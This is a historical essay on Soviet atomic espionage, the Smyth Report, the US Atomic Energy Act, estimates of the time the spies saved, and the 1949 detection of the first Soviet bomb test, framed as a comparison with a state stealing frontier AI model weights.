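# The Revelation of Soviet Atomic Espionage, the Hydrogen Bomb Decision, and the Comparison with Stolen AI Weights

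## The American atomic monopoly and the secrecy around it, 1945 to 1949

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Two revelations then changed what Americans believed about that monopoly. On 23 September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The Soviets had carried out the test in secret on 29 August, and Americans came to call it Joe-1, after Joseph Stalin. On 2 February 1950 British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the American bomb during the war and had passed its design to Soviet intelligence. Two days before the arrest Truman had ordered work on a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, and on 10 March he approved an all-out programme to develop it and prepare to produce it. Rearmament and the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg followed. Some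 of the consequences came from the test alone, or were under way before either the test or the theft became public, but the events were so close together that it is easy to attribute these consequences to the theft.

The episode bears on what would follow if the public learned that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier AI model, one at or near the highest capability of its time. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them and has suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training. A bomb design is also information, but a country that stole one in 1945 still had to produce the bomb's fissile material, which was most of the work.

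### How the two kinds of bomb work

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. When a neutron strikes a suitable nucleus, the nucleus splits into lighter ones and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the reaction multiplies. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain this reaction. *Building the Bombs* (Loeber, 2002), a history of the American weapons complex, puts the theoretical yield of one kilogram of uranium-235 at 17,000 tons of TNT.

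The fissile material in an atomic bomb has to come together very fast, because the heat of the reaction drives it apart and stops the reaction. The Hiroshima bomb used a gun to fire one piece of uranium into another. A plutonium bomb built that way would fizzle, so the Nagasaki bomb used implosion, in which explosives compressed a plutonium core until it sustained a chain reaction.

Few materials can fuel an atomic bomb. One is uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so engineers can separate the two only by exploiting the slight difference in their mass. Another is plutonium-239, which hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it by bombarding uranium-238 with neutrons, and chemists can then extract it because it is a different element. In 1942 nobody knew which route would work on an industrial scale.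 Loeber recounts that Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, decided to pursue three methods of separating uranium and one of producing plutonium at the same time.

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Its fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, sometimes with tritium, a heavier and much scarcer form. Deuterium nuclei fuse only at hundreds of millions of degrees, so the designers looked to a fission bomb to supply the heat. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), the hydrogen bomb was attractive because its fuel cost cents per gram, while fissile material cost hundreds of dollars, and because the size of the explosion depended only on the amount of fuel. The scientists spoke of a weapon a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

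In February 1944, physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bombs, began to fear that the deuterium in the first hydrogen bomb concept, later called the Classical Super, would lose heat too quickly to ignite. Adding tritium would help, but tritium was extremely hard to produce, so the laboratory's leaders gave the project a low priority for the rest of the war without dropping it. Galison and Bernstein find that leading government advisers endorsed further work on the weapon from early 1947 until September 1949, though some had doubts. The hydrogen bomb was therefore an existing but not urgent project when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

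### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published a book about how it had made the bombs. It became known as the Smyth Report, after its author, the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. In an account later published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, Smyth wrote that Truman made the final decision to publish on the recommendation of Vannevar Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General Leslie Groves and others. Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme.

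The Smyth Report was meant both to inform the public and to limit what former project workers could disclose, and these purposes conflicted. Smyth wrote in his introduction that citizens could decide policy wisely only if they were informed. In the foreword, Groves threatened anyone who disclosed more with severe penalties under the Espionage Act. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) traces how this conflict shaped the text. The report kept basic nuclear physics, but Groves and his advisers removed implosion entirely, along with the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Hanford, the Washington State site that made the plutonium, had used a fifth of the project's resources but got only two paragraphs. Groves did ask for more names to be included, because scientists who felt cheated of credit might reveal secrets when claiming it later.

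Critics thought he had guarded the wrong things. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had patented the idea of a chain reaction in 1934, objected that the book marked out the route every other country would need to follow. In *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, a symposium on Michael Gordin's history of the monopoly, Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011) agree that the book showed Soviet planners the scope and general direction of a successful programme. A country starting in 1945 could read in it which ways of making fissile material had worked, whereas the Americans had had to try several without knowing which would succeed.

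Soviet readers certainly studied the Smyth Report closely. Their Russian translation includes a sentence about an unforeseen effect that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors, which American editors had deleted from the Princeton edition. Barton Bernstein, writing in the same symposium, considers it still rather unclear how much time the book saved them, because so much of the record of the Soviet project remains closed. Groves was arguing about technical detail and Szilard about the outline. The Soviet Union got the outline from the published book and details that Groves had cut, above all implosion, from its spies.

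### The Canadian spy case and the Atomic Energy Act

The first public sign of those spies came from Ottawa, where Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy, defected on 5 September 1945 with 109 documents on Soviet espionage. Prime Minister Mackenzie King hoped at first to keep the affair quiet, and it became public only in February 1946. The documents exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, who had given Soviet officers samples of enriched uranium and a written report on atomic research. May's information was useful, but neither he nor anyone else in Canada knew how to build a bomb.

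King's government appointed two justices of the Supreme Court of Canada to investigate. A press caption under their photographs, *Investigate Espionage*, included American officials' assurance that no material information on the bomb could have got out. This was reasonable with regard to Canada, but it didn't address what agents inside Los Alamos might have done.

Congress was deciding who should control atomic energy when the news arrived. Legislators had turned against a first bill, which the Army had helped to draft, because it gave the military too much power. Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill was initially close to the views of the Manhattan Project's scientists, according to a historical note, *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. In March 1946 the chemist Harold Urey complained that spy-scare stories were pushing Congress back towards military control, as the Gisborne Herald reported in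 *No Atomic Secret* (1946). Urey favoured control by scientists, so his complaint is stronger evidence of scientists' fears than of what influenced senators.

The bill kept atomic energy under civilian control, but its rules on information became stricter. An earlier version had a section headed "Dissemination of Information", which called for releasing nuclear technology liberally. The law that Truman signed on 1 August 1946 replaced it with a section headed "Control of Information", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The spy case came between the two versions and may have contributed to the change, but the timing doesn't prove it.

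The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material and using that material for power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged safe to publish. Such information was secret from the moment it existed, even if no official had classified it. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it, while anyone who meant only to give a foreign nation an advantage faced up to twenty years in prison. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of people seeking access, with a temporary exception for those to whom the Manhattan Project had already given it. Congress also barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other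 countries, including Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, until it was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed.

Under the same law, the President appointed the AEC's five members with the Senate's consent. The AEC owned all fissile material in the country and every plant able to make enough of it for a bomb. It could build weapons only with the President's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year. The President also set the yearly output of fissile material and decided when to hand weapons to the armed forces.

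Several bodies around these two could advise or object. The General Advisory Committee (GAC), nine civilians appointed by the President, advised the AEC on scientific and technical matters. Its chairman in 1949 was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, handled all atomic legislation, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". McMahon chaired the Joint Committee in 1949. A Military Liaison Committee could take a dispute with the AEC to the service secretaries and through them to the President.

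The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, gave the President military advice separately. Truman also consulted a Special Committee made up of the Secretaries of State and Defense and the AEC chairman. *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), an internal statement from the end of his presidency, records an understanding that he wanted this committee's advice before any decision on major production goals, deployment or use, and that the Joint Chiefs kept their statutory role. The statement came after the hydrogen bomb decision, but officials in the same three posts advised him on that too. Under this arrangement, a few dozen people could debate a new weapon in secret before the President made the decision.

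### The failure of international control

Congress had made any sharing of information conditional on international safeguards, and in 1946 the United States tried to negotiate them. A committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, and a panel under David Lilienthal, who later became the AEC's first chairman, proposed an international authority that would own the facilities and materials needed for atomic weapons. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch as negotiator. Baruch added penalties for violators that no country could veto, and presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead a treaty that would ban atomic weapons first and leave verification until later. The Soviet Union abstained when the American plan came to a vote on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

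The main obstacle was the order of steps. The American plan released information in stages, and Bernstein argues in the symposium by Schweber and colleagues that this alone made it unacceptable to the Soviet leadership. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors early and trust the United States to share its knowledge later. If the Americans had backed out midway, they would have kept their monopoly and learned a good deal about Soviet industry.

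The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* puts more weight on both sides' unwillingness to bargain. American officials would not give up the bomb without firm controls while Soviet troops in Europe outnumbered their own rapidly demobilising army, and a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted freedom from outside interference. The two explanations are compatible. Ethan Pollock, another contributor to the symposium, doubts that a different American approach would have changed much, since Stalin would still have wanted his own bomb.

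### What Americans expected in mid-1949

With no agreement in force, the monopoly would last until Soviet scientists built a bomb. In the autumn of 1945 Groves had estimated that this would take five to twenty years, and he thought twenty more likely. He counted on the West's control of uranium ore, though the Americans knew little about deposits inside the Soviet Union, and he underestimated Soviet physicists. Later intelligence estimates varied, but the first Soviet test came sooner than officials generally expected.

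The monopoly had less military value than much of the American press supposed. According to Bernstein, war planners expected a conflict with the Soviet Union in Europe to be long and to depend heavily on conventional forces. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, Truman refused to endorse planning for the bomb's use. Bernstein doubts that the bomb deterred Stalin, who he thinks had no real intention of attacking. This is a judgement, since archival evidence about the Kremlin's plans remains thin.

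Congress had strong confidence in the secret. On the evening of 14 July 1949, Truman called military, diplomatic and congressional leaders to Blair House to discuss closer atomic cooperation with Britain. Reporters found out and guessed that the subject was Russia and the bomb. At the Cabinet meeting the next morning, Vice President Alben Barkley said that the government could not risk releasing the truth (Truman Library, *Cabinet Meeting, July 15, 1949*). McMahon told Acheson by telephone that two members of the Joint Committee, Senators William Knowland and Eugene Millikin, had offered to resign from it (Truman Library, *Memo of Telephone Conversation*, 1949).

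The committee met Acheson, by then Secretary of State, on 27 July, a month before the Soviet test. Most members welcomed his assurances about consulting Congress, but some still disliked the idea of sharing with Britain. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper called any proposal to give away "our secrets" offensive. Millikin thought that the United States "held all the aces" and could get whatever it wanted from the British, according to the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949). They were the two senators most opposed to a deal, but they were also among the few legislators with a right to know about the programme. In the recorded discussion, nobody suggested that the Soviet Union might already have the secrets the two senators were refusing to share with Britain.

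## What the spies gave the Soviet Union and how much time it saved

Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a description of the Nagasaki bomb on 2 June 1945, six weeks before the Americans tested the design. The Soviets had already had it for four years when Senators Hickenlooper and Millikin objected to sharing atomic secrets with Britain in July 1949. It is harder to establish how much sooner the Soviet Union got a bomb because of Fuchs and the other spies. Estimates of the time saved range from none to ten years.

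### What each source passed on

Fuchs joined British atomic research in Birmingham in May 1941. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union the following month, he offered the Soviets his help through a German communist in London. For two years he told an agent of Soviet military intelligence everything he knew about the British project. In December 1943 he moved to New York with a group of British scientists to work on gaseous diffusion. This method separates uranium-235 by pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. According to Loeber, Fuchs gave his courier, Harry Gold, engineering details of the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, including the use of nickel powder to make the barriers.

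Loeber doubts that this early material was critical to the Soviets, but *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, presents it as very damaging. Of the three separation methods the Americans had tried, diffusion had proved so superior that they used almost nothing else after the war. A country that knew this could avoid the Americans' false starts. The Soviet Union still worked on electromagnetic separation as well as diffusion, and it produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Fuchs's diffusion data may have helped with later Soviet bombs, but it did not help produce fissile material for the first one.

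His reports from Los Alamos, where he arrived in August 1944, mattered much more to Joe-1. In February 1945 he passed on the critical mass of plutonium, the principle of implosion and the reason a plutonium bomb needs it. Some nuclei in reactor-made plutonium split spontaneously and release neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, which shoots one piece of plutonium into another, those neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. In June he added a sketch of the bomb with its important dimensions. He also described the initiator, a small neutron source that starts the chain reaction at the right moment, and the tamper, a heavy shell that briefly holds the exploding core together.

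Theodore Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at eighteen, was the youngest physicist at Los Alamos. He thought an American monopoly on the bomb was dangerous, and in October 1944 he and a college friend, Saville Sax, contacted a Soviet agent in New York. That December he gave Sax an account of the implosion concept, two months before Fuchs supplied his. In August 1945 he gave several more papers to another courier, Lona Cohen, who carried them out of New Mexico in a box of tissues. Loeber finds that Hall's information closely resembled Fuchs's, except that Hall knew nothing about initiators.

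The Joint Committee's 1951 report was the first public accounting of the damage, but it did not name Hall, one of the two physicists who had passed on the implosion design. American codebreakers had identified him through Venona, the secret programme that decrypted Soviet intelligence cables. But he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him that March, and using the cables in court would have exposed the programme.

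David Greenglass was an Army machinist at Los Alamos. He worked on moulds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that direct the force of the explosion inwards, and gave Gold sketches of them on 3 June 1945, the day after Gold had met Fuchs. He later testified that he also supplied a diagram of the whole bomb. He could not provide a mathematical formula for the lenses when a Soviet official asked for one. Gold later offered to visit him again, but Gold's superior said it was not worth the trouble. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ranked Greenglass last of the four betrayers it listed, but said he might have passed on workshop knowledge that Fuchs lacked.

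The other two on the list had worked on reactors. Alan Nunn May gave the Soviets samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233. The uranium-235 weighed 162 micrograms, which was enough for laboratory measurements, but a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima needed hundreds of millions of times as much. His knowledge was probably worth more, because on visits to the project's Chicago laboratory he had learned about problems that the builders of the Hanford reactors had overcome. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born reactor physicist, fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950. The committee had no evidence that he had spied before then, but it ranked him second to Fuchs because it reasoned that the Soviets now had everything he knew. Anything he first told them in 1950 came too late to help with Joe-1.

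Venona also revealed sources the committee did not list. Loeber describes two, known by their code names, who reported part of the diffusion process and the layout of an Oak Ridge plant.

### Distrust and the value of a second source

For a long time the Soviet leadership made little use of the intelligence it received. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the author of the standard history *Stalin and the Bomb*, discusses a British report of July 1941, which concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that the work could be finished within a few years. A Soviet source in London, whom Holloway identifies as John Cairncross, got the report to Moscow that October, as the German army approached the city. Lavrenti Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police, thought the material from his British agents was too good and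 suspected a trap. Stalin was also sceptical. He believed the first reports were meant to draw scarce resources away from the war, according to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), which cites Russian publications.

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who became scientific director of the Soviet project, first saw the British report about a year after it arrived. He concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. Even so, his laboratory had only 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists.

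The Soviets were suspicious enough to value a second source for the implosion design even where it added nothing new. If American counterintelligence had fed Fuchs a false design, Hall would probably have described something different. Loeber quotes a KGB colonel, Vladimir Barkovsky (whose name he spells "Barovsky"), as saying that information was certain to be reliable when two unconnected sources agreed on it. The comparison could confirm only what both men knew, so Fuchs's account of the initiator remained uncorroborated. The Trinity test and the bombing of Nagasaki then showed that the American design worked, but not whether the Soviet Union had an accurate and complete description of it.

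Kurchatov had his physicists check the intelligence by redoing much of the work. He could not tell most of them about the spying, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars and let them do their own studies, according to an account of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Many assumed that another Soviet group had been working on the same problems, and some were upset to learn about the spying decades later.

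The physicists had strong reasons to be thorough. They told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the first test failed, with execution for some and long prison terms for others. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but thinks the story shows how the physicists understood their position. Beria remained distrustful until the explosion, and shortly after it he asked a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 whether this one had looked the same.

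### Uranium and the plutonium route

Groves had counted on a Soviet shortage of uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium supplies. The shortage was real at first. Soviet planners knew of some deposits in Central Asia, but in August 1945 they did not know where to find enough uranium for a bomb.

The uranium shortage first eased in 1945, when a Soviet mission to Germany that included Yulii Khariton, later the chief designer of the bomb, found a hundred tons of hidden uranium oxide. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that this had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. If Kurchatov was right, the stockpile saved as much time on that reactor as all the spying saved on the bomb, by the lower estimates. A larger supply came from big deposits that prospectors found in the Soviet zone of Germany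 in 1946. According to figures Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project in 1951, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

The Soviet Union's uranium ore was scarce and low-grade, which favoured plutonium. The historian Michael Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that the ore was adequate for making plutonium in reactors, but that separating enough uranium-235 from it for a gun bomb would have been slower and more expensive. A reactor that makes plutonium can run on natural uranium. Implosion also reduces the fissile material a bomb needs, because compressing the core lowers its critical mass. The Nagasaki bomb, which used implosion, contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, while the Hiroshima bomb, a gun bomb, contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

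But plutonium was useful only to a country that could make implosion work. Fuchs and Hall supplied the implosion design, which the Smyth Report had left out, and so weakened the American policy of controlling uranium as well as the policy of secrecy.

Holloway gives less weight to the uranium ore than to the difficulty of enriching it. He says the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type uranium weapon if the Soviet Union had obtained highly enriched uranium sooner. On this view, Soviet planners pursued both uranium and plutonium, and plutonium was ready first. They had not settled on it in advance as the better route.

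### The estimates of time saved

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in April 1951 that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Greenglass and May had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The committee reasoned that if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would be at least 18 months further on. This argument estimates how much the information would have helped the Americans, but it does not show how quickly Soviet scientists could have found the same answers or what was holding them up. Asked about the report in the House of Commons that June, the British Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, said that nobody outside the Soviet Union could know how much atomic knowledge it possessed (Hansard, 1951).

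*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report of November 1950, said that Gordon Dean, then chairman of the AEC, had put the gain from Fuchs alone at between one and two years. According to a recollection published by Salon (2017), the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov told a visitor that the spies had saved one or two years at most, and that the Soviets had to produce the explosives, reactors and plutonium themselves. Flerov had reason to play down the spies' part, and American officials, who had lost the secrets, had reason to emphasise it, so their near agreement makes the estimates somewhat more credible.

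In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the fullest study of the Soviet programme, Holloway concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, because it already had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry and competent engineers. Before the German invasion, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated a critical mass of ten kilograms. Flerov and a colleague had discovered spontaneous fission in uranium in 1940, so Soviet physicists would have understood at once what Fuchs told them about spontaneous fission in plutonium. They had not discovered this themselves because they had no plutonium to measure.

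In a document collection for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Burr (2009) writes that intelligence saved the Soviets a year or two. He cites Holloway for this figure, so it should not count as a separate estimate.

Higher estimates have less support. Loeber reports a general belief that the thefts saved three to five years, but admits that nobody knows for sure. William Laurence, a *New York Times* science writer whom the Joint Committee quoted, was convinced that the Soviet Union had gained at least three years and possibly ten. In the same passage, he wrote that Fuchs's former colleagues at Los Alamos estimated the gain at a year or more.

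At the other extreme, Gordin thinks it is an open question whether the Soviets saved any time. They checked and rechecked the stolen data and adapted it to their own materials, and this work may have taken as much time as the data saved. He concedes that they "surely saved much uncertainty". One reply is that checking a design is normally easier than inventing it. The Soviet physicists who verified implosion knew that a solution existed and roughly what it looked like, which those at Los Alamos had not known when they started.

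Trinity took place on 16 July 1945 and Joe-1 on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later. Adding each estimate of the time saved to the date of Joe-1 gives the date when the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb without spying. Holloway gave that date directly, so the time saved is the difference between it and the date of Joe-1.

| Estimate | Time saved | Soviet bomb without spying |
|---|---|---|
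| Gordin | Possibly none | As early as August 1949 |
| Dean | 1 to 2 years | August 1950 to August 1951 |
| Flerov | At most 1 or 2 years | By August 1951 |
| Burr, citing Holloway | 1 or 2 years | August 1950 to August 1951 |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | At least 18 months | End of February 1951 or later |
| Holloway | About 16 to 40 months | 1951 or 1952 |
| Loeber | 3 to 5 years | August 1952 to August 1954 |
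| Laurence | 3 to 10 years | August 1952 to August 1959 |

American intelligence analysts, who did not know about the spies, forecast in October 1946 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to a CIA history of the estimates. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. The analysts had very little evidence about the Soviet programme, so the gap between their forecast and the test may reflect only that lack of evidence, rather than time the spies saved.

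### What held the Soviet programme up

Whether stolen information brought the test forward depends on what was delaying the programme. Until August 1945, it was delayed because the government had not made it a priority. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, although he had been receiving reports on Western bomb research for years. Holloway judges that espionage would have played an even larger part if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to those wartime reports.

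After that, the limiting step was plutonium. The experimental reactor started up in December 1946. The encyclopedia article *Soviet atomic bomb project* dates the start of the production reactor to mid-1948 and the first plutonium metal to mid-1949. The test followed within a few months. Its speed alarmed Washington, but it was well behind the Soviet schedule, since Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947.

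These dates weaken Gordin's argument, at least as it applies to the bomb design. Khariton's weapons laboratory opened in the spring of 1946, and its staff could check the stolen design while others built reactors. Checking did not delay the test as long as the design was ready when the plutonium was, and finishing the design earlier than that did not bring the test forward. The stolen design therefore saved only the extra time the Soviets would have needed, once they had the plutonium, to finish an implosion bomb of their own design.

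The American record gives a rough idea of how long that might have been. Los Alamos established in mid-1944 that reactor-made plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb, and tested an implosion bomb a year later, so the design and the material were ready at about the same time. Without espionage, Soviet physicists would have needed plutonium from their own reactors to discover the problem. If they had discovered it when the production reactor started in mid-1948 and needed one to three years to solve it, they would have tested a bomb between mid-1949 and mid-1951. They might have discovered it sooner from small samples made in the experimental reactor.

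If the Soviets had taken longer to make implosion work, they could have fallen back on the gun design, which the Smyth Report had described. They would then have had to wait for enriched uranium, which they first obtained in 1951. That agrees well with Holloway's date of 1951 or 1952, though it is not a firm upper limit. Soviet enrichment also drew on stolen data. It might have taken longer without that data, or less time if the government had put more resources into enrichment.

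A much later date, such as the end of Loeber's range or most of Laurence's, would be right only if the spies had greatly sped up the production of fissile material, and the evidence for that is thin. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy observed that Fuchs knew more about uranium than about plutonium, and that without an informant on reactors the Soviets would have had a wide gap to fill themselves. The committee could only speculate that Pontecorvo had filled that gap. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected claims by former intelligence officers that spies, not physicists, had been responsible for the bomb. Their case is strong for plutonium production but weaker for the design, since Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had chosen to copy the American bomb because they were under pressure to build one quickly.

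A saving of one to three years therefore fits the evidence best, and the known dates make the lower half of that range easier to explain. Gordin's point about uncertainty also bears on the time saved. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium that had taken about a year to produce. If an untried home-grown design had failed, its builders would have had to find the fault and make more plutonium before trying again. The stolen design reduced the risk of that delay, even if it did little to bring forward the earliest possible test date.

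## How the first Soviet test was detected and announced, August to October 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its copy of the Nagasaki bomb near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, at seven in the morning on 29 August 1949, and did not announce the test. The United States had no agents in the country who could have reported it, but detected radioactive dust from the explosion over the Pacific, using a system that had been running routinely only since that spring. The public learned of the test when Truman, after some hesitation, announced it.

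### The detection system

In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a former banker who had just joined the AEC, asked who was watching for foreign atomic tests. Nobody was. Instruments could in principle detect an explosion from its ground tremors, its sound, or the radioactive debris it threw into the air. In September Dwight Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, gave the job to the Army Air Forces. Two days later they became a separate service, the Air Force, which set up a secret office called AFOAT-1 to run the detection system.

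Oppenheimer expected the debris from a high-altitude explosion to be too fine and scattered to collect. That December an advisory panel he chaired expressed "grave doubts" that any suitable technique existed. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, the solution came from Tracerlab, a small Boston company that made radiation instruments. Its chief scientist, Frederick Henriques, calculated that the vaporised bomb would condense into particles large enough for a filter to catch. American tests in the Pacific in spring 1948 proved him right, while the seismic and acoustic methods did poorly.

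Money was a further obstacle. Doyle Northrup, AFOAT-1's technical director, later described the budget fight in the CIA's classified journal (Northrup and Rock, *The Detection of Joe 1*, 1966). The office had asked for 30 million dollars for one year's research and development, but the Defense Department's research board cut this to 12 million and then to 6 million. On 16 September 1949 the board ordered the programme to stop spending. By then chemists were already analysing the Soviet debris, and the board's chairman reversed the order.

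### Alert 112

On 3 September a WB-29, a bomber converted for weather reconnaissance, flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. One of its filter papers, exposed to the airstream for three hours at 18,000 feet, registered 85 radioactive counts per minute. AFOAT-1 had lowered the alert threshold from 100 to 50 only a month before. The previous 111 alerts had all had natural causes, but a second paper from the same aircraft registered 153, and the rate at which the radioactivity was falling suggested fresh fission products. A chart in the Washington analysis centre, left over from Friday's intelligence briefing, gave 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet bomb.

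The Air Force sent out every aircraft it could, without telling the crews what they were looking for. By 16 September they had flown 92 special missions, from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles, and had collected more than 500 radioactive samples. On 9 September the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman a cautious one-page report (Hillenkoetter, in *Report of Surveillance*, 1949). He listed four possible causes of the radioactivity: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet atomic plant.

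That same afternoon the radioactive air was heading out over the Atlantic, and the Air Force wanted the British to sample it. This was awkward for Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, because senators had objected only weeks earlier to sharing atomic secrets with Britain. According to *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, telling the British might have technically violated the Atomic Energy Act. Wilson telephoned their representative anyway, and he spent most of the night at the Pentagon exchanging teletype messages with London. British aircraft picked up more of the debris. Burr points out that they might have missed it without the warning, because their next routine flight was not due until 14 September.

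Tracerlab's chemists had meanwhile been working out the age of the debris. Fission produces many radioactive isotopes, each of which decays at its own known rate. The chemists dissolved the filters, separated isotopes of elements such as barium, cerium and zirconium, and calculated from the amounts when each isotope had formed. In a bomb they all form in the same instant, but in a reactor they build up over months, so debris from a reactor accident would give a spread of dates. The dates agreed, as expected from a bomb. Los Alamos analysed a sample independently and found that most of the radioactivity came from fission products probably no more than a month old.

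The Navy had a cheaper method, which was to collect debris that rain had washed out of the air. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (1996), describe how they and their colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory put up aluminium roofs of a thousand square feet in Washington and at Kodiak, Alaska, and drained the rainwater into tanks. They added aluminium sulphate, which formed flakes that carried the radioactive particles to the bottom. The Kodiak samples gave tens of thousands of counts per minute, and the Navy scientists concluded on 22 September that the fission had probably happened no earlier than 24 August. They had asked for 80,000 dollars for a network of such stations, while AFOAT-1 wanted 32 million for its aircraft.

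Meteorologists traced the radioactive air back along the winds to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. This method fixed the date much more precisely than the location. The first tracks placed the source in Asia, within a band of longitude that covered most of the Soviet Union.

William Webster, who handled atomic energy for the Secretary of Defense, foresaw that some people would refuse to believe a conclusion based on such indirect evidence. He suggested a panel of eminent scientists, and Vannevar Bush agreed to chair it. The other members were Oppenheimer, the former AEC commissioner Robert Bacher and Admiral William Parsons. On 19 September they questioned the scientists who had collected and analysed the samples, with a British delegation present. They concluded unanimously that the evidence was "consistent with the view" that an atomic bomb had exploded. Webster's own superior, Secretary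 of Defense Louis Johnson, had been among the doubters the week before the panel met, siding with the 5 per cent of experts who were not convinced.

### What the debris proved

The debris proved that a large amount of material had undergone fission at one moment in late August. AFOAT-1 also concluded that the bomb had a plutonium core inside a uranium tamper. Plutonium and uranium-235 leave different mixtures of isotopes when they split, and the samples contained neptunium-239, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. The Bush panel supported AFOAT-1's analysis, though Hewlett and Duncan note that the bomb's composition was still uncertain when the panel met.

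Firmer evidence came after the announcement. Navy chemists separated plutonium from the Kodiak rainwater, and its mixture of isotopes showed that it came from an explosion rather than a reactor leak. Analysts also rechecked acoustic records in which they had first found nothing and discovered weak signals at two stations. Northrup and Rock report that these signals established that the test took place at Semipalatinsk and had a yield of about 20 kilotons, close to that of the Nagasaki bomb.

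The debris did not show that the design was stolen. Chemists could learn from it what the bomb contained and something of how it worked, but not how its designers had found out how to build it. Invention & Technology asserts that the likeness to the Nagasaki bomb revealed espionage on a massive scale, but any country that built a plutonium bomb would have had to use some form of implosion. American analysts did not infer espionage from the debris at the time either. In July 1950, five months after Fuchs's arrest, the CIA still did not believe that the Soviets had benefited from penetrating the Manhattan Project, according to the CIA historian Donald Steury (Steury, in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, 2005).

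### Truman's decision to announce the test

The government began preparing an announcement on the day the Bush panel met. Carlton Savage, a State Department official, recorded in a memorandum (Savage, 1949) that his superior gathered a small group at 5:30 that afternoon to draft answers to the questions the announcement would raise. Two days later the group heard that the President was not ready to make it.

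The AEC's commissioners wanted the news made public quickly. About three hundred people already knew, and Bacher thought a leak was inevitable. The AEC was also legally required to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy informed, but had so far told it nothing. General James McCormack, of the AEC's staff, flew to Martha's Vineyard to fetch the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, from his holiday, and on 20 September Lilienthal urged Truman to announce the news quickly.

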